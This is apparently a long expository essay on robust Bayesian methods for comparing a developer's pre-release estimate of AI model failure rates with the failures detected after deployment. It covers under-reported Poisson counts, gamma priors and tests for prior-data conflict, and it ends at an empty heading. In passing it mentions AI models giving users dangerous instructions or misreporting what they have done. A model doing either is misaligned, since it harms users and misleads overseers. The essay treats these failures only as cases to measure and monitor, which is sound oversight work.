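# When Deployment Failure Counts Contradict a Pre-Release Risk Estimate: Prior-Data Conflict and Robust Bayesian Methods

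## The question and the counting model behind it

Before releasing an AI model, a developer can make a pre-release estimate of how often the model will fail in a particular way, such as giving a user dangerous instructions or misreporting what it has done. After the release, the developer counts the failures that come to light. The estimate and the count may disagree, occasionally by a lot. For example, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI's forecast for one kind of misbehaviour in its model GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. Statisticians call the general problem prior-data conflict, and they have several incompatible ways of handling it.

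A developer can learn little from comparing the two numbers directly. Counts of rare events vary a good deal by chance, so two or three failures should not surprise a developer who expected one. Users also leave some failures unreported and automated monitors miss others, so a count of zero may mean a safe model or poor monitoring.

When a failure is rare, the developer also can't avoid the problem by measuring its rate properly before launch. Williams and colleagues studied deployment simulation, which uses the unreleased model to rerun past user conversations. They point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million. (The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%.) For failures this rare, the estimate has to rest partly on judgement, drawn from earlier models and from tests that try to provoke the failure.

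### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics treats such an estimate as a probability distribution, which states how probable the developer considers each possible failure rate. This distribution is called the prior because it comes before the deployment data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed count under each possible failure rate. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood at every rate, then rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior, the distribution for the failure rate once the count is known. The posterior gives more weight than the prior to rates that made the count probable, and less to the others.

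Calculating a likelihood requires a counting model, which describes how a failure rate produces an observed count of failures. Its first component is exposure, the amount of use over which failures could occur. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn that a count is not a rate without a measure of exposure, such as miles, task-hours or tool calls. In their data from four companies testing self-driving cars in California, ranking the companies by number of events gives a different order than ranking them by events per mile.

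The estimate and the count must also refer to the same kind of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) projects the expected number of failures in deployment as the failure probability per query times the number of queries, and it varies the definition of failure. In 9,000 responses per model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1% of the time and Google's Gemma almost never did, while Gemma failed to refuse 14.1% of the time, much more often than GPT-OSS. The model with the higher failure rate therefore depends on which kind of failure is counted. A developer who estimates one kind and counts the other will find a contradiction even if the estimate is good.

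### Counting failures when some go unseen

Suppose that failures occur independently of one another, at a constant average rate λ per unit of exposure, over N units. The number of failures then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare independent events, with mean λ × N. Now suppose that each failure has the same probability d of coming to the developer's notice, independently of the rest. This d is the detection rate. The number of detected failures, K, is again Poisson, with a smaller mean:

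K ~ Poisson(λ × N × d)

*Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) describes this two-step construction as the usual approach to under-reported counts and applies a version of it to health records. The construction works because randomly sorting independent events into seen and unseen leaves two thinner streams, each still independent. Exposure N and detection rate d enter the model only through their product, the effective exposure E = N × d. A thousand conversations under a monitor that catches one failure in ten give the same effective exposure as a hundred under a perfect monitor.

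The mean of K depends on the product of λ and d, so the count alone cannot separate them. As Brennan and colleagues note, many events with a low rate of reporting look the same as few events with a high one. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) has the same problem when no observations are completely reported. An AI developer might get such observations from a sample of conversations that reviewers read in full. Without them, the developer has to make an assumption about d.

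The model also treats every detected failure as real, which is often untrue of raw flags. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) used three language models to sort 6,639 public incident reports into categories of security risk, then checked a sample by hand. The share of correct labels ranged from 13% to 93% across categories, so they correct each count for both false alarms and missed cases. Below, we assume that someone has checked and confirmed each detected failure, so only missed failures can make the count wrong.

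### A worked example

Any prior can go into this model, but a gamma distribution keeps the arithmetic short. Gamma distributions cover the positive numbers and have two settings, a shape a and a rate b (a setting of the prior, not the failure rate). The density at λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ), with mean a/b and variance a/b². Viewed as a function of λ, the Poisson likelihood of K detections is proportional to λ^K × e^(−Eλ). Multiplying the two gives

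λ^(a+K−1) × e^(−(b+E)λ)

which is another gamma density. The posterior is therefore gamma(a + K, b + E). To update, the developer adds the detections to a and the effective exposure to b. This also gives a rough reading of the prior itself: a gamma(a, b) prior carries about the weight of a failures already seen in b units of fully observed use.

Suppose a developer measures exposure in units of 10 million conversations and uses a gamma(2, 2) prior for the failure rate. The prior mean is 1 failure per unit, and the rate has a 95% probability of being below about 2.4. The developer is claiming to know roughly as much as if they had seen two failures in 20 million perfectly monitored conversations.

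The model then handles 100 million conversations, so N = 10. The developer assumes a detection rate of 10%, which makes the effective exposure E = 10 × 0.1 = 1. The 10% is illustrative, and Lambros and Wilson assumed a lower figure, about 1%, where they had no direct measurement of the share of cases their classifier found. At the developer's mean rate, ten failures should occur and one should be detected. If exactly one had been detected, the posterior would have been gamma(3, 3), with the same mean of 1 and a slightly smaller standard deviation (0.58, down from 0.71).

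Six come to light.

To judge how surprising that is, one could compute the Poisson probability of six at a failure rate of exactly 1. But the developer never committed to exactly 1. The fairer calculation averages the Poisson probabilities over all failure rates, weighting each rate by its prior probability. The result is the prior predictive distribution: the probabilities that the prior and the counting model together assign to each possible count before anyone has seen a count. With a gamma prior it is a negative binomial distribution,

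P(K = k) = [Γ(a + k) / (Γ(a) × k!)] × (b/(b + E))^a × (E/(b + E))^k

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. With a = b = 2 and E = 1 this shrinks to (k + 1) × (4/9) × (1/3)^k.

| Detected failures | Prior predictive probability | Probability if the rate were exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4% | 36.8% |
| 1 | 29.6% | 36.8% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 6.1% |
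| 4 | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 6 or more | 0.7% | 0.06% |

Both columns have a mean of one detection, but the prior predictive distribution has a variance of 1.5 rather than 1 because it includes the developer's uncertainty about the rate as well as random variation in the count. Ignoring that uncertainty would understate the probability that the developer's prior implies for six or more detections by a factor of more than eleven.

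### Bad luck, a bad prior or a bad counting model

The high count may be due to chance. A count of six or more has a prior probability of 0.7%, so about one deployment in 146 would produce it even if the prior and counting model were sound. That is rare for a single estimate, but developers make many. For example, OpenAI tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. If a developer made 20 independent estimates like the one above, all of them sound, there would still be a 13% chance of at least one count this extreme. More data can help show whether chance was the cause, since a lucky or unlucky streak should not persist.

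Or the prior may be in the wrong place. At a failure rate of 6 per unit, exactly six detections would be an ordinary result, with probability 16%. At a rate of 1, the probability is 0.05%. Even at 2.4, near the top of the range the developer took seriously, the probability of six or more is only about 4%. A rate of 6 would explain the count, but the prior probability of a rate that high or higher is about one in 12,500. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, define this pattern as prior-data conflict: the prior puts most of its weight on failure rates that make the observed count surprising, although other rates would explain it.

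The remaining possibility is that the counting model is wrong. If the monitors actually catch 60% of failures, ten failures would yield six detections on average, so the developer's rate of 1 was right and the error was in E. The assumption that failures occur independently at a constant rate may also be wrong. Under a Poisson model the variance of a count equals its mean, but real counts often vary more, which statisticians call overdispersion. Pan and colleagues looked for it in 479 disengagements, in which a self-driving test car left autonomous mode. After they allowed for mileage and a time trend, the monthly counts varied about twice as much as a Poisson model permits for Waymo and three times as much for Pony AI, but barely more than it permits for Cruise and Zoox. Waymo's cars seemed to be improving slightly when the analysis used Poisson error margins, but the trend was indistinguishable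 from no change once the margins reflected the actual variation.

There are similar grounds for suspicion with chatbots. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between models, partly, it seems, because the developer was changing the model's standing instructions. Lambros and Wilson expected overdispersion, meaning incident counts that scatter more widely than a Poisson distribution permits, so they used a negative binomial in their counting model instead. The prior predictive above is also negative binomial, but its extra spread comes from the developer's ignorance of a single fixed rate. A single total count is not enough to tell these two sources of spread apart.

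Evans and Moshonov recommend checking the counting model first and looking for prior-data conflict only if the model survives, because comparing the prior with the data makes no sense when the model linking them is wrong. The developer's total of six detections cannot discredit the Poisson model by itself, since some failure rate would make any total unremarkable. The developer also needs to know how the six were spread over time. Suppose the 100 million conversations fell evenly over ten weeks. Under the Poisson model, each detection is equally likely to land in any week, whatever λ is and whatever the prior was, and the chance that all six land in the same week is one in 100,000. A cluster like that would point to a common cause, such as a faulty update or one persistent user, and would give little reason to blame the prior. An even spread would offer some reassurance about independence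 and constancy but none about the detection rate, because a monitor that steadily catches 60% of failures produces the same sort of weekly pattern as one that steadily catches 10%.

Suppose the six detections are well spread and the developer still believes its 10% estimate. There are four main views about what to do next. The first and simplest is to compute the posterior and stop, on the grounds that Bayes' rule has already weighed the estimate against the count. The second is to compare the count with the prior predictive distribution first, and not to rely on the posterior if the count falls too far into the tail. The third is that the developer should have built the possibility of serious error into the prior before launch, so that a surprising count automatically shifts weight away from the original estimate. The fourth and most cautious is to avoid choosing a single prior, and to report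 only the conclusions that hold under every prior consistent with what the developer can defend.

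## First view: update the estimate and do nothing more

With a gamma(2, 2) prior, an effective exposure of 1 and six detections, the posterior is gamma(8, 3). Its mean is 8/3, or about 2.7 failures per 10 million conversations, up from 1 before launch. According to the first view, the developer should use 2.7 from now on and need not ask whether the original estimate was sound.

That may sound complacent, but the statisticians Bruno de Finetti and Dennis Lindley had a serious argument for it.

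### Why the prior already covers six detections

De Finetti and Lindley were subjective Bayesians, who treat a probability as one person's degree of belief. In *Bayesianism*, de Finetti (1974) held that prior and posterior probabilities differ only in when a person holds them and what information the person has at the time. The theory requires these beliefs to be coherent, meaning that together they obey the rules of probability. Someone with incoherent beliefs can be offered a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to them but together lose money whatever happens.

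Coherence connects beliefs that may seem separate. Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, gives an example with two abstract events, and its numbers can be applied to model safety. Suppose a developer thinks that an unsafe model would produce a detected failure in its first week with probability 0.7, and a safe one with probability 0.4. After seeing such a failure, the developer would consider the model 50% likely to be unsafe. These three numbers imply a 36% prior probability that the model is unsafe, which falls to 22% if the week passes without a detected failure. A developer who says 30% instead of 22% would be inconsistent, even though each number looks reasonable on its own.

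In the worked example, the prior and the counting model likewise determine the estimate for every possible count. The posterior mean after K detections is (2 + K)/3, so zero detections give 0.67, one gives 1, and each further detection adds a third. If gamma(2, 2) was the developer's sincere opinion, they had in effect agreed before launch that six detections would raise their estimate of the rate to 2.7. Lindley, paraphrasing de Finetti and admitting some exaggeration, advises statisticians to think while constructing the model and leave the rest to the computer.

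The update takes the surprising count into account. A count of six is 314 times as probable at a failure rate of 6 as at a rate of 1. But the prior density is about 3,700 times higher at 1 than at 6, so the posterior density is still about 12 times higher at 1.

The result also makes sense if we treat the prior as data from 20 million earlier conversations with two failures. Adding six failures in the equivalent of 10 million conversations gives eight in 30 million, or 2.7 per 10 million. The statistician Stephen Senn used this similarity between priors and data in his reply to the philosopher Deborah Mayo's *Can You change your Bayesian prior?* (2015). He argued that changing a prior is illegitimate because no statistical procedure lets people change their data.

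However, an analyst who really had those two samples might doubt that they shared a failure rate. If the rate were the same, the chance of six or more of the eight failures landing in the smaller sample would be 2%. *"Philosophy of Statistics": Nelder on Lindley* (2012) reproduces a comment on Lindley's paper in which the statistician John Nelder raised this kind of worry. Nelder wrote that analysts can assume several data sets belong together even when the data strongly suggest otherwise, and that in the same way "we can be coherent and wrong".

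### What is wrong with switching priors

Suppose the developer sees the six detections, decides that gamma(2, 2) was a mistake and substitutes a wider prior. Consider a bet that pays $1 if a later audit finds a failure rate above 2.4, with all money returned unless exactly six failures are detected. Before launch, the developer's fair price for this bet was 57 cents, because the original posterior gives a 57% probability of a rate above 2.4. If the new prior raises that probability to 90%, the developer will now pay 90 cents to buy back a bet they would have sold for 57. An opponent who expected the switch could profit from it, and could add a small side bet against a count of six to guarantee a profit at any count.

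But the opponent has to see the switch coming, so the argument is much stronger against planning to switch than against changing one's mind over something unforeseen. Lindley (1980) accepts this in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, saying that a scientist must honour bets made in advance but may take a different attitude to new bets once the event has happened. In his example, people who have considered what they would believe if it rained may think differently when it does rain, because they had not thought about wet clothes. By this standard, a developer may think again after reading the six conversations and finding that they all involve a feature nobody had considered. Embarrassment at the number six is not a good enough reason, since the prior and the counting model had already assigned that count a probability of 0.4%.

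Senn (2011), in *You May Believe You Are a Bayesian But You Are Probably Wrong*, thinks de Finetti's theory is stricter than this and never allows going back to revise the prior. De Finetti did consider it "usually dishonest" to change a prior in order to reach a preferred decision. In a passage that Mayo quotes, the statistician David Cox warned that people who revise their priors after seeing the data can make even very surprising effects seem plausible. For example, a company whose monitors found no failures might lower its prior estimate of the risk and claim that it had been confident all along.

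### Cromwell's rule

Relying on Bayes' rule alone is only safe if the prior doesn't rule out the true failure rate. The rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a rate with a prior probability of zero still has a probability of zero after any count. If the developer had ruled out all rates above 2.4, the probability of those rates would still be zero after six thousand detections.

Lindley therefore proposed an additional requirement in 1980, which he named Cromwell's rule after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. When a quantity has a finite number of possible values, none of them should have probability zero. When it is continuous, like a failure rate, its probability density should be above zero everywhere. Lindley exempts questions that logic can settle.

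He gives the example of a person who is sure that a sequence of zeros and ones behaves like fair coin tosses. After 100 zeros in a row, this person still assigns a probability of one half to the next digit being zero. These beliefs are coherent, but no scientist would have much regard for them.

The gamma(2, 2) prior satisfies Cromwell's rule because its density is positive at every rate above zero. The developer's counting model violates the rule by fixing the detection rate at exactly 10%, which gives every other value a probability of zero. Even where the developer follows the rule, it ensures only that enough evidence can eventually overcome the prior, and the amount needed may be very large.

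### A posterior that never accepts the count

Six detections at an effective exposure of 1 suggest a failure rate of 6, if one ignores the prior. In general this data-only estimate is K/E. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the data-only estimate and the prior mean a/b:

(a + K)/(b + E) = [b/(b + E)] × (a/b) + [E/(b + E)] × (K/E)

In the example the prior mean has a weight of two thirds and the data-only estimate a weight of one third, which gives (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 6 = 8/3. Dividing the posterior mean by K/E gives the fraction of the data-only estimate that the developer ends up accepting:

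[E/(b + E)] × (1 + a/K)

As K grows, a/K shrinks to nothing and the fraction tends to E/(b + E). Here the limit is one third.

| Detected failures | Data-only estimate | Posterior mean | Posterior mean as a share of the data-only estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 44% |
| 60 | 60 | 20.7 | 34% |
| 600 | 600 | 200.7 | 33% |

The weights depend on b and E but not on K, so the developer decided how far to trust the count before counting anything. A count sixty times higher than expected gets the same weight as one that matches the estimate.

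The shape of the gamma distribution is responsible. At high failure rates its density falls off exponentially, like e^(−bλ), and the Poisson likelihood contains a similar factor, e^(−Eλ). Whether the prior or the data dominates therefore depends on the sizes of b and E, however extreme the count. (Priors that fall off more slowly do give way, as the third view requires.)

The posterior is also misleadingly precise. After 60 detections it has a mean of 20.7 and a standard deviation of 2.6, so the data-only estimate of 60 is 15 standard deviations away. Relative to its mean, the posterior is narrower than it was after six detections, although the conflict is much worse.

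De Finetti and Lindley would reply that people with different priors come to agree once there is enough evidence. Evans and Moshonov add that the effect of the prior vanishes as the data increase, so a large enough sample makes a conflict harmless. In this statistical model, however, more data means more effective exposure. Suppose the true rate is 6, and each round of 100 million conversations brings six detections. The posterior mean after each of the first four rounds is 2.7, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.3. The weight on the data reaches 90% after 18 rounds, when the posterior mean is 5.5. By then the deployed model has handled 1.8 billion conversations and failed about 1,080 times.

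### Two models in conflict

The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a parallel case with normal distributions in *It's not "prior-data conflict", it's a conflict between prior model and data model*. The prior has a mean of 0, the data give an estimate of 10, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule combines them into a normal posterior with a mean of 5, which is five standard deviations from both the prior mean and the data estimate. The posterior's own standard deviation is 0.7, exactly what it would have been if the two had agreed, so the result, as Gelman says, "just pops out with no red flags".

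The calculation does not reveal the problem because its last step, the rescaling, divides by the overall probability of the observed count. In the developer's case that probability was only 0.4%, which is a sign of trouble, but the division removes it from the result. In *Answering two questions, one about Bayesian post-selection inference*, Gelman (2024) similarly distinguishes updating, which needs only the prior and the likelihood of the data that occurred, from checking a model, which also needs the probabilities of data that might have occurred.

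Lindley would not have considered the missing warning a defect. He argued in 1980 that all observations are unusual in some way, so an improbable result is a reason to abandon a model only if a reasonable alternative would explain it. He imagined two sequences of zeros and ones that are equally improbable as fair coin tosses. The digits alternate in the first sequence, which suggests that each depends on the one before. The ones in the second fall exactly on the prime-numbered places, and no sensible mechanism comes to mind, so one can only accept that something odd has happened.

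This is a reasonable point, but it gives the developer little comfort because there are plausible alternatives. The new model may be less like its predecessors than the developer assumed, or the monitors may be better than expected.

Gelman concludes that the prior and the data don't conflict directly. His example is Mississippi, where reading scores rose strikingly after a change in education policy. Many dramatic gains reported earlier in education, however, had turned out to come from selection or manipulation. That history is evidence against the new policy only if the policy resembles a random draw from past interventions, as the prior model assumes. Treating the scores as evidence for the policy depends on the data model, which assumes that they are unbiased measurements of something that would otherwise have stayed roughly stable.

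In the same way, the developer's evidence from earlier models is compatible with six confirmed failures. The two conflict only if the developer also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones and that the monitors catch 10% of failures. The first view is poorly suited to this problem because it holds the detection rate fixed and updates only the estimated failure rate, so any error in the rest of the model distorts that estimate.

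### Better elicitation

A subjective Bayesian has a good answer to much of this, which is that nobody should have used a convenient gamma prior without also believing it. De Finetti thought that simple distributions were fairly harmless when they roughly matched a person's true opinion, "otherwise not". On this account, the limit of E/(b + E) comes from a careless choice of the prior's shape, not from Bayes' rule. The remedy is better elicitation, meaning more careful questioning to find out what the person believes.

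The questions can be about imaginary data. De Finetti suggests gauging people's scepticism about a claimed extraordinary ability by asking how many successes in a row would bring them to even odds. Before launch, the developer could similarly ask what they would believe after 60 detections. Under gamma(2, 2), the answer is a rate of about 21. If the developer would instead conclude that the original estimate was worthless, then gamma(2, 2) was not their prior, and they can replace it without incoherence because no data have arrived.

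I think this reply succeeds against the table above, but it requires the developer to judge the prior's far tail, which is difficult. The posterior after a surprising count depends on that tail, and few people have firm opinions about chances of one in many thousands. Gelman (2012), in *Philosophy of Bayesian statistics*, finds it absurd to suppose that anyone could simply write down a distribution representing their uncertainty. He asks why someone who could do that wouldn't look at the data and write down the posterior directly. Lindley's answer is that going through the prior keeps the conclusions for all possible data consistent with one another. That is a reason to use a prior, but it doesn't make the tail easier to judge. Mayo reports that even I. J. Good, who recommended testing priors against imaginary results, conceded that people might sometimes have to change their priors after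 seeing real results.

Senn points out that using a provisional prior causes a problem even when the prior passes. Suppose the developer would have dropped gamma(2, 2) after six detections, but only one arrives and they keep it. The resulting gamma(3, 3) posterior is too confident, because the calculation assumes the developer would have kept the prior whatever happened.

### When other people rely on the estimate

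So far we have assumed that the prior is one person's opinion. A company's pre-release estimate is more likely to be a compromise between several people, some of whom want to launch. De Finetti allowed a prior to express somebody else's opinion, or a sample of different opinions, as long as the analyst said which opinions and why, so his allowance does not cover an unexplained figure that nobody in particular believes.

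Coherence also does not prevent overconfidence. If the company had used a gamma(2, 20) prior, with a mean of 0.1, six detections would have produced a posterior mean of 0.38. The weight on the data would have been 1/21, or about 5%. The more a company claims to know before launch, the less weight its update gives to the deployment data, and the calculation is just as coherent. A regulator or customer has no reason to accept the result unless they share the prior.

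Evans and Moshonov acknowledge the view that a subjective prior needs no checking, since the person who holds it might reasonably keep it despite a conflict. They do not insist that the person give it up, but they consider it informative to know whether there is a conflict and how it affects the conclusions, especially when other people will use the analysis. A company that published only its revised rate of 2.7 would hide that it had expected 1 and that its monitoring, on its own assumptions, indicated 6.

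## Second view: test the estimate against the counts first

On the second view, the developer starts by checking the overall probability of the observed count, which serves only as a divisor on the first view. If the prior made a count like six very improbable, nobody should rely on the posterior mean of 2.7 until someone has tried to find out why.

The general method, which the statistician George Box proposed in 1980, is to check how far out in the tails of the prior predictive distribution the observed data lie. Box tested the prior and the counting model together, so a bad result could be due to either. Evans and Moshonov narrowed the method in 2006 so that it tests only the prior.

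### From ten weekly counts to one total

Suppose the developer has ten weekly counts that add up to six. The six detections could all fall in week four, or one could fall in each of the first six weeks. With even traffic and a Poisson model, the second pattern is 720 times as probable as the first, whatever the prior. A test on the full list of weekly counts would therefore treat the cluster as far more surprising, and the developer might blame the prior for a difference it doesn't affect.

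Evans and Moshonov's remedy is to test a minimal sufficient statistic. A statistic is sufficient if it keeps all the information in the data about the failure rate, and minimal if it condenses the data as far as possible without losing any of that information. In the Poisson model with known exposure, the minimal sufficient statistic is the total count, K.

Two theorems support this choice. By Theorem 1, the prior predictive distribution of the remaining data, given a sufficient statistic, does not depend on the prior. Here the sufficient statistic is the total number of failures. Once it is known, the probability of any given weekly pattern is the same at every failure rate, so averaging over the rates gives that same probability whatever weights the prior assigns. Only the total can therefore be evidence for or against the prior.

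Theorem 2 covers the most extreme conflict, in which the prior gives no probability to any failure rate that could have produced the data. The observed total then has a prior predictive probability of zero, and the theorem guarantees that a test of the total detects the conflict. A developer who claimed that the failure rate was exactly zero would be in this position after one confirmed failure.

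The same reasoning splits a Bayesian analysis into three parts. The distribution of the data given the total involves neither the failure rate nor the prior, so the developer can use it to test the counting model. The developer then uses the prior predictive distribution of the total to test the prior. Only if the model and the prior both pass does the developer use the posterior to draw conclusions about the rate.

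The test starts with the counting model because neither a better prior nor more data can fix a bad model. Evans and Zheng (2026), in *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief*, apply these ideas to particle counts with background noise and remark that a defective prior is much easier to replace than a defective model.

Unfortunately, the weekly pattern reveals nothing about the detection rate, so an error in the assumed 10% will pass the test of the counting model and then show up as a conflict with the prior. (This is Gelman's point about two models in conflict.)

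Evans and Moshonov also want to remove variation unrelated to the failure rate. In their example, a measurement comes from one of two instruments chosen at random, and the analyst should use the predictive distribution for the instrument that was actually used. A developer should treat traffic the same way. If the model had handled 200 million conversations instead of the expected 100 million, the developer should use the actual figure, which would raise the probability of six or more detections from 0.7% to 6%.

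### Computing the P-value

Evans and Moshonov measure surprise with a P-value. It is the total prior predictive probability of all the values of the statistic that are no more probable than the observed one. Writing m(k) for the prior predictive probability of a count k,

P = sum of m(k) over every k for which m(k) ≤ m(observed count)

Their example has ten trials, each with the same unknown probability of failure. The prior for that probability is Beta(5, 20), which has a mean of 0.2 and most of its weight below 0.5. They simulated the trials with a true failure probability of 0.9, and nine failed. Under this prior, only ten failures would have been less probable, so P = m(9) + m(10) = 0.000117, which is clear evidence of conflict.

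They then simulated ten trials with a true failure probability of 0.25. One trial failed, and they report P = 0.737. By their own definition, P should be 1, because one failure is the most probable count under this prior. The reported value leaves out the probability of the observed count. Neither value indicates a conflict.

For the developer's six detections, at an assumed detection rate of 10%, the steps are as follows.

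1. The six are well spread over the ten weeks, so the counting model survives.
2. The minimal sufficient statistic is the total, K = 6.
3. The prior predictive probability of exactly six detections is 0.0043.
4. The prior predictive probabilities fall steadily from zero upwards, so the counts no more probable than six are six, seven, eight and so on. Adding them up gives P = 5/729, or 0.0069.

In general, P = (1 + 2k/3)/3^k for this prior and exposure.

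| Detected failures | P-value | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 7.2 |

The usual cut-off is 0.05, which is the default in a clinical-trial software package that Penn (2026) describes in *bayprior*. At that level, four detections are enough for the developer's estimate to fail the test. The last column gives what Penn calls the S-value, the negative base-2 logarithm of P. Six detections are about as surprising as seven heads in a row from a fair coin.

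Zero detections have a P-value of 1 because zero is the most probable count. So with this little effective exposure, the test can show that an estimate was too low, but not that it was too high.

Small counts also require the exact calculation. Penn's package uses a normal approximation, which divides the gap between the prior mean and the observed rate by their combined standard error. With the usual standard error for a count, √K/E, six detections give 5/√6.5 = 1.96 and a P-value of 0.0499, which is only just a conflict and is seven times the exact figure. The approximation understates the conflict because it calculates the standard error from the observed count, so a higher count increases the standard error as well as the gap.

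The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (NUREG/CR-6823, 2003) describes a similar test for the rates of equipment failures and other rare events at nuclear power plants. When analysts see more events than they expected from the prior, section 6.2.3.5 advises them to compute the prior probability of at least that many. When they see fewer, they compute the probability of at most that many. A small probability means that the rate expected under the prior is lower than the data indicate in the first case, or higher in the second. With a gamma prior, the handbook's formula is the negative binomial used here, so six detections again give 0.0069.

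Testing the posterior against the count instead would be a mistake. The posterior after six detections is gamma(8, 3), which gives an 8% probability of six or more detections in another 100 million conversations. The count looks unremarkable by this test because the same six detections have already raised the prediction. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, explain that such P-values in effect use the data twice, and that they tend to cluster around one half as information accumulates, even when something is wrong. They recalibrate a posterior P-value by calculating how often the prior and model would produce one that low. Here the result is again 0.0069, the probability of six or more detections under the prior.

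### Two later checks

Nott, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict Using Prior-to-Posterior Divergences*, start from how much the data changed the analyst's beliefs. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior:

KL = ∫ log[posterior(λ)/prior(λ)] × posterior(λ) dλ

The divergence is zero if the data leave the prior unchanged and grows as the posterior moves away from it. The P-value is the prior predictive probability of a divergence at least as large as the observed one. In an example using stomach cancer deaths in Missouri's 20 largest cities, centring the prior on a death rate about 45% lower reduced the P-value from 0.58 to 0.03.

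For the developer, the divergence is 0.04 after one detection, 0.14 after zero and 1.71 after six. Only counts above six would have changed the developer's beliefs more, so P is again 0.0069. The two methods differ at zero detections, where the new P-value is 0.70 instead of 1, because finding no failures changes the developer's beliefs more than finding one does.

A different plan shows more clearly what the divergence adds. Suppose the developer had intended to withdraw the model at the sixth detection, which came just as the effective exposure reached 1. The count is then fixed in advance and the exposure t varies, with a prior predictive density proportional to t^5/(2 + t)^8. Evans and Moshonov's P-value for t = 1 is 0.25. It is this large because very long waits also have a low density, and their total probability under the prior is fairly high. But if the developer records the logarithm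 of the exposure, the P-value drops to 0.02, because changing the scale of a continuous quantity stretches some regions and compresses others, which changes where the density is low. Nott and colleagues point out that a sufficiently extreme change of scale can produce any answer. Their own check depends only on the prior and posterior, and gives 0.07 on either scale.

A plain count doesn't have this problem, because relabelling the possible counts doesn't change their probabilities. So for the original plan, the divergence check is mostly another way to compute the same number.

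The other check comes from Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019), in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*. It places the developer's prior inside a larger family of priors, indexed by a parameter γ, and measures how quickly the probability of the data would rise if γ moved away from the developer's value γ₀:

S = d/dγ log p(data | γ), at γ = γ₀

They call S a score statistic. A large S means a small change to the prior in the chosen direction would have made the data much more probable. The P-value is the prior predictive probability of a score at least as large as the one observed.

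If the family consists of gamma(2, b) priors and the direction is towards smaller b, which means higher failure rates, the score is the posterior mean minus the prior mean. After six detections it is 8/3 − 1 = 5/3. The score rises with every additional detection, so P is again 0.0069. The agreement between checks is no extra evidence against the estimate, because with a single total they all rank the high counts in the same order. Penn gives a similar warning about the five diagnostics in *bayprior*, which all depend on the distance between the prior and the data relative to their spreads.

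The advantage of the score check is that the analyst can choose which kind of conflict it looks for. In simulations with three possible outcomes, Nott and colleagues started from a prior that treated the outcomes alike. One family of alternative priors thickened the tails of that prior, and another shifted probability towards the first outcome. Each family was better at detecting the kind of conflict it represented. A developer who tracks many kinds of misbehaviour could use one check to look for a general underestimate and another to look for an underestimate in a single suspect category.

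They also tried the check on counts from a quantum optics experiment in which three detectors registered 180, 31 and 30 photons (scaled down about tenfold from the real counts). A prior based on a symmetrical apparatus gave a P-value of 0.00004, while one based on the true, distorted geometry gave 0.56, so the apparent conflict came from a false belief about the equipment. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) extends the method to models that combine several sources of evidence.

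### Is the cut-off arbitrary?

A count of four detections fails the check at the 5% level and passes at the 1% level, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either level. Evans and Moshonov say they use a P-value partly because no clear alternative exists, and they recommend also plotting the predictive distribution. Nott and colleagues use the P-value to calibrate surprise and deny that it measures evidence. Penn proposes adding a continuous measure, bits of surprise, because these checks usually lack the power to support a decision to accept or reject.

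These replies are honest, but they don't give a developer a rule for deciding. The check's lack of power is also more worrying than its arbitrariness. If the true failure rate is 3, three times the developer's estimate, the chance of four or more detections is only 35%, so the check would miss the error about two times in three. Even at a true rate of 6, it would miss the error 15% of the time. Passing the check with two or three detections is therefore weak support for the estimate, and a developer should not advertise it as validation.

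### Does the stopping rule matter?

The developer who planned to stop at the sixth detection gets the same posterior, gamma(8, 3), as the one who planned to watch 100 million conversations. Yet Evans and Moshonov's P-value is 0.25 for the first and 0.007 for the second. Anyone who thinks inference should depend only on the likelihood of the observed data will see this as a reason to reject such checks altogether.

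Evans and Moshonov discuss a case of this themselves. With a uniform prior for the probability that a conversation contains a failure, a developer who samples 100 conversations and finds a failure in one gets a P of 1, because the prior makes every count from 0 to 100 equally probable. A developer who samples until the first failure, and finds it in the hundredth conversation, gets a P of 1/100, even though the posterior is the same. They explain the difference by arguing that sampling until a failure occurs makes sense only if failures are possible, so a prior with weight on every interval around zero doesn't suit that design.

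That can't be the whole answer, because the developer's gamma(2, 2) prior gives only a 2% probability to rates below 0.1, and the P-value still changed from 0.007 to 0.25. A better defence is that the check measures surprise, which, unlike the posterior, depends on what else could have happened, and the two plans allow different outcomes.

The nuclear handbook's one-sided version mostly avoids the difficulty. Getting six or more detections by an exposure of 1 is the same event as getting the sixth detection by then, so the probability is 0.0069 under both plans. A developer who mainly fears having underestimated the failure rate therefore has a good reason to prefer the one-sided calculation.

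### Vague priors pass and precise priors fail

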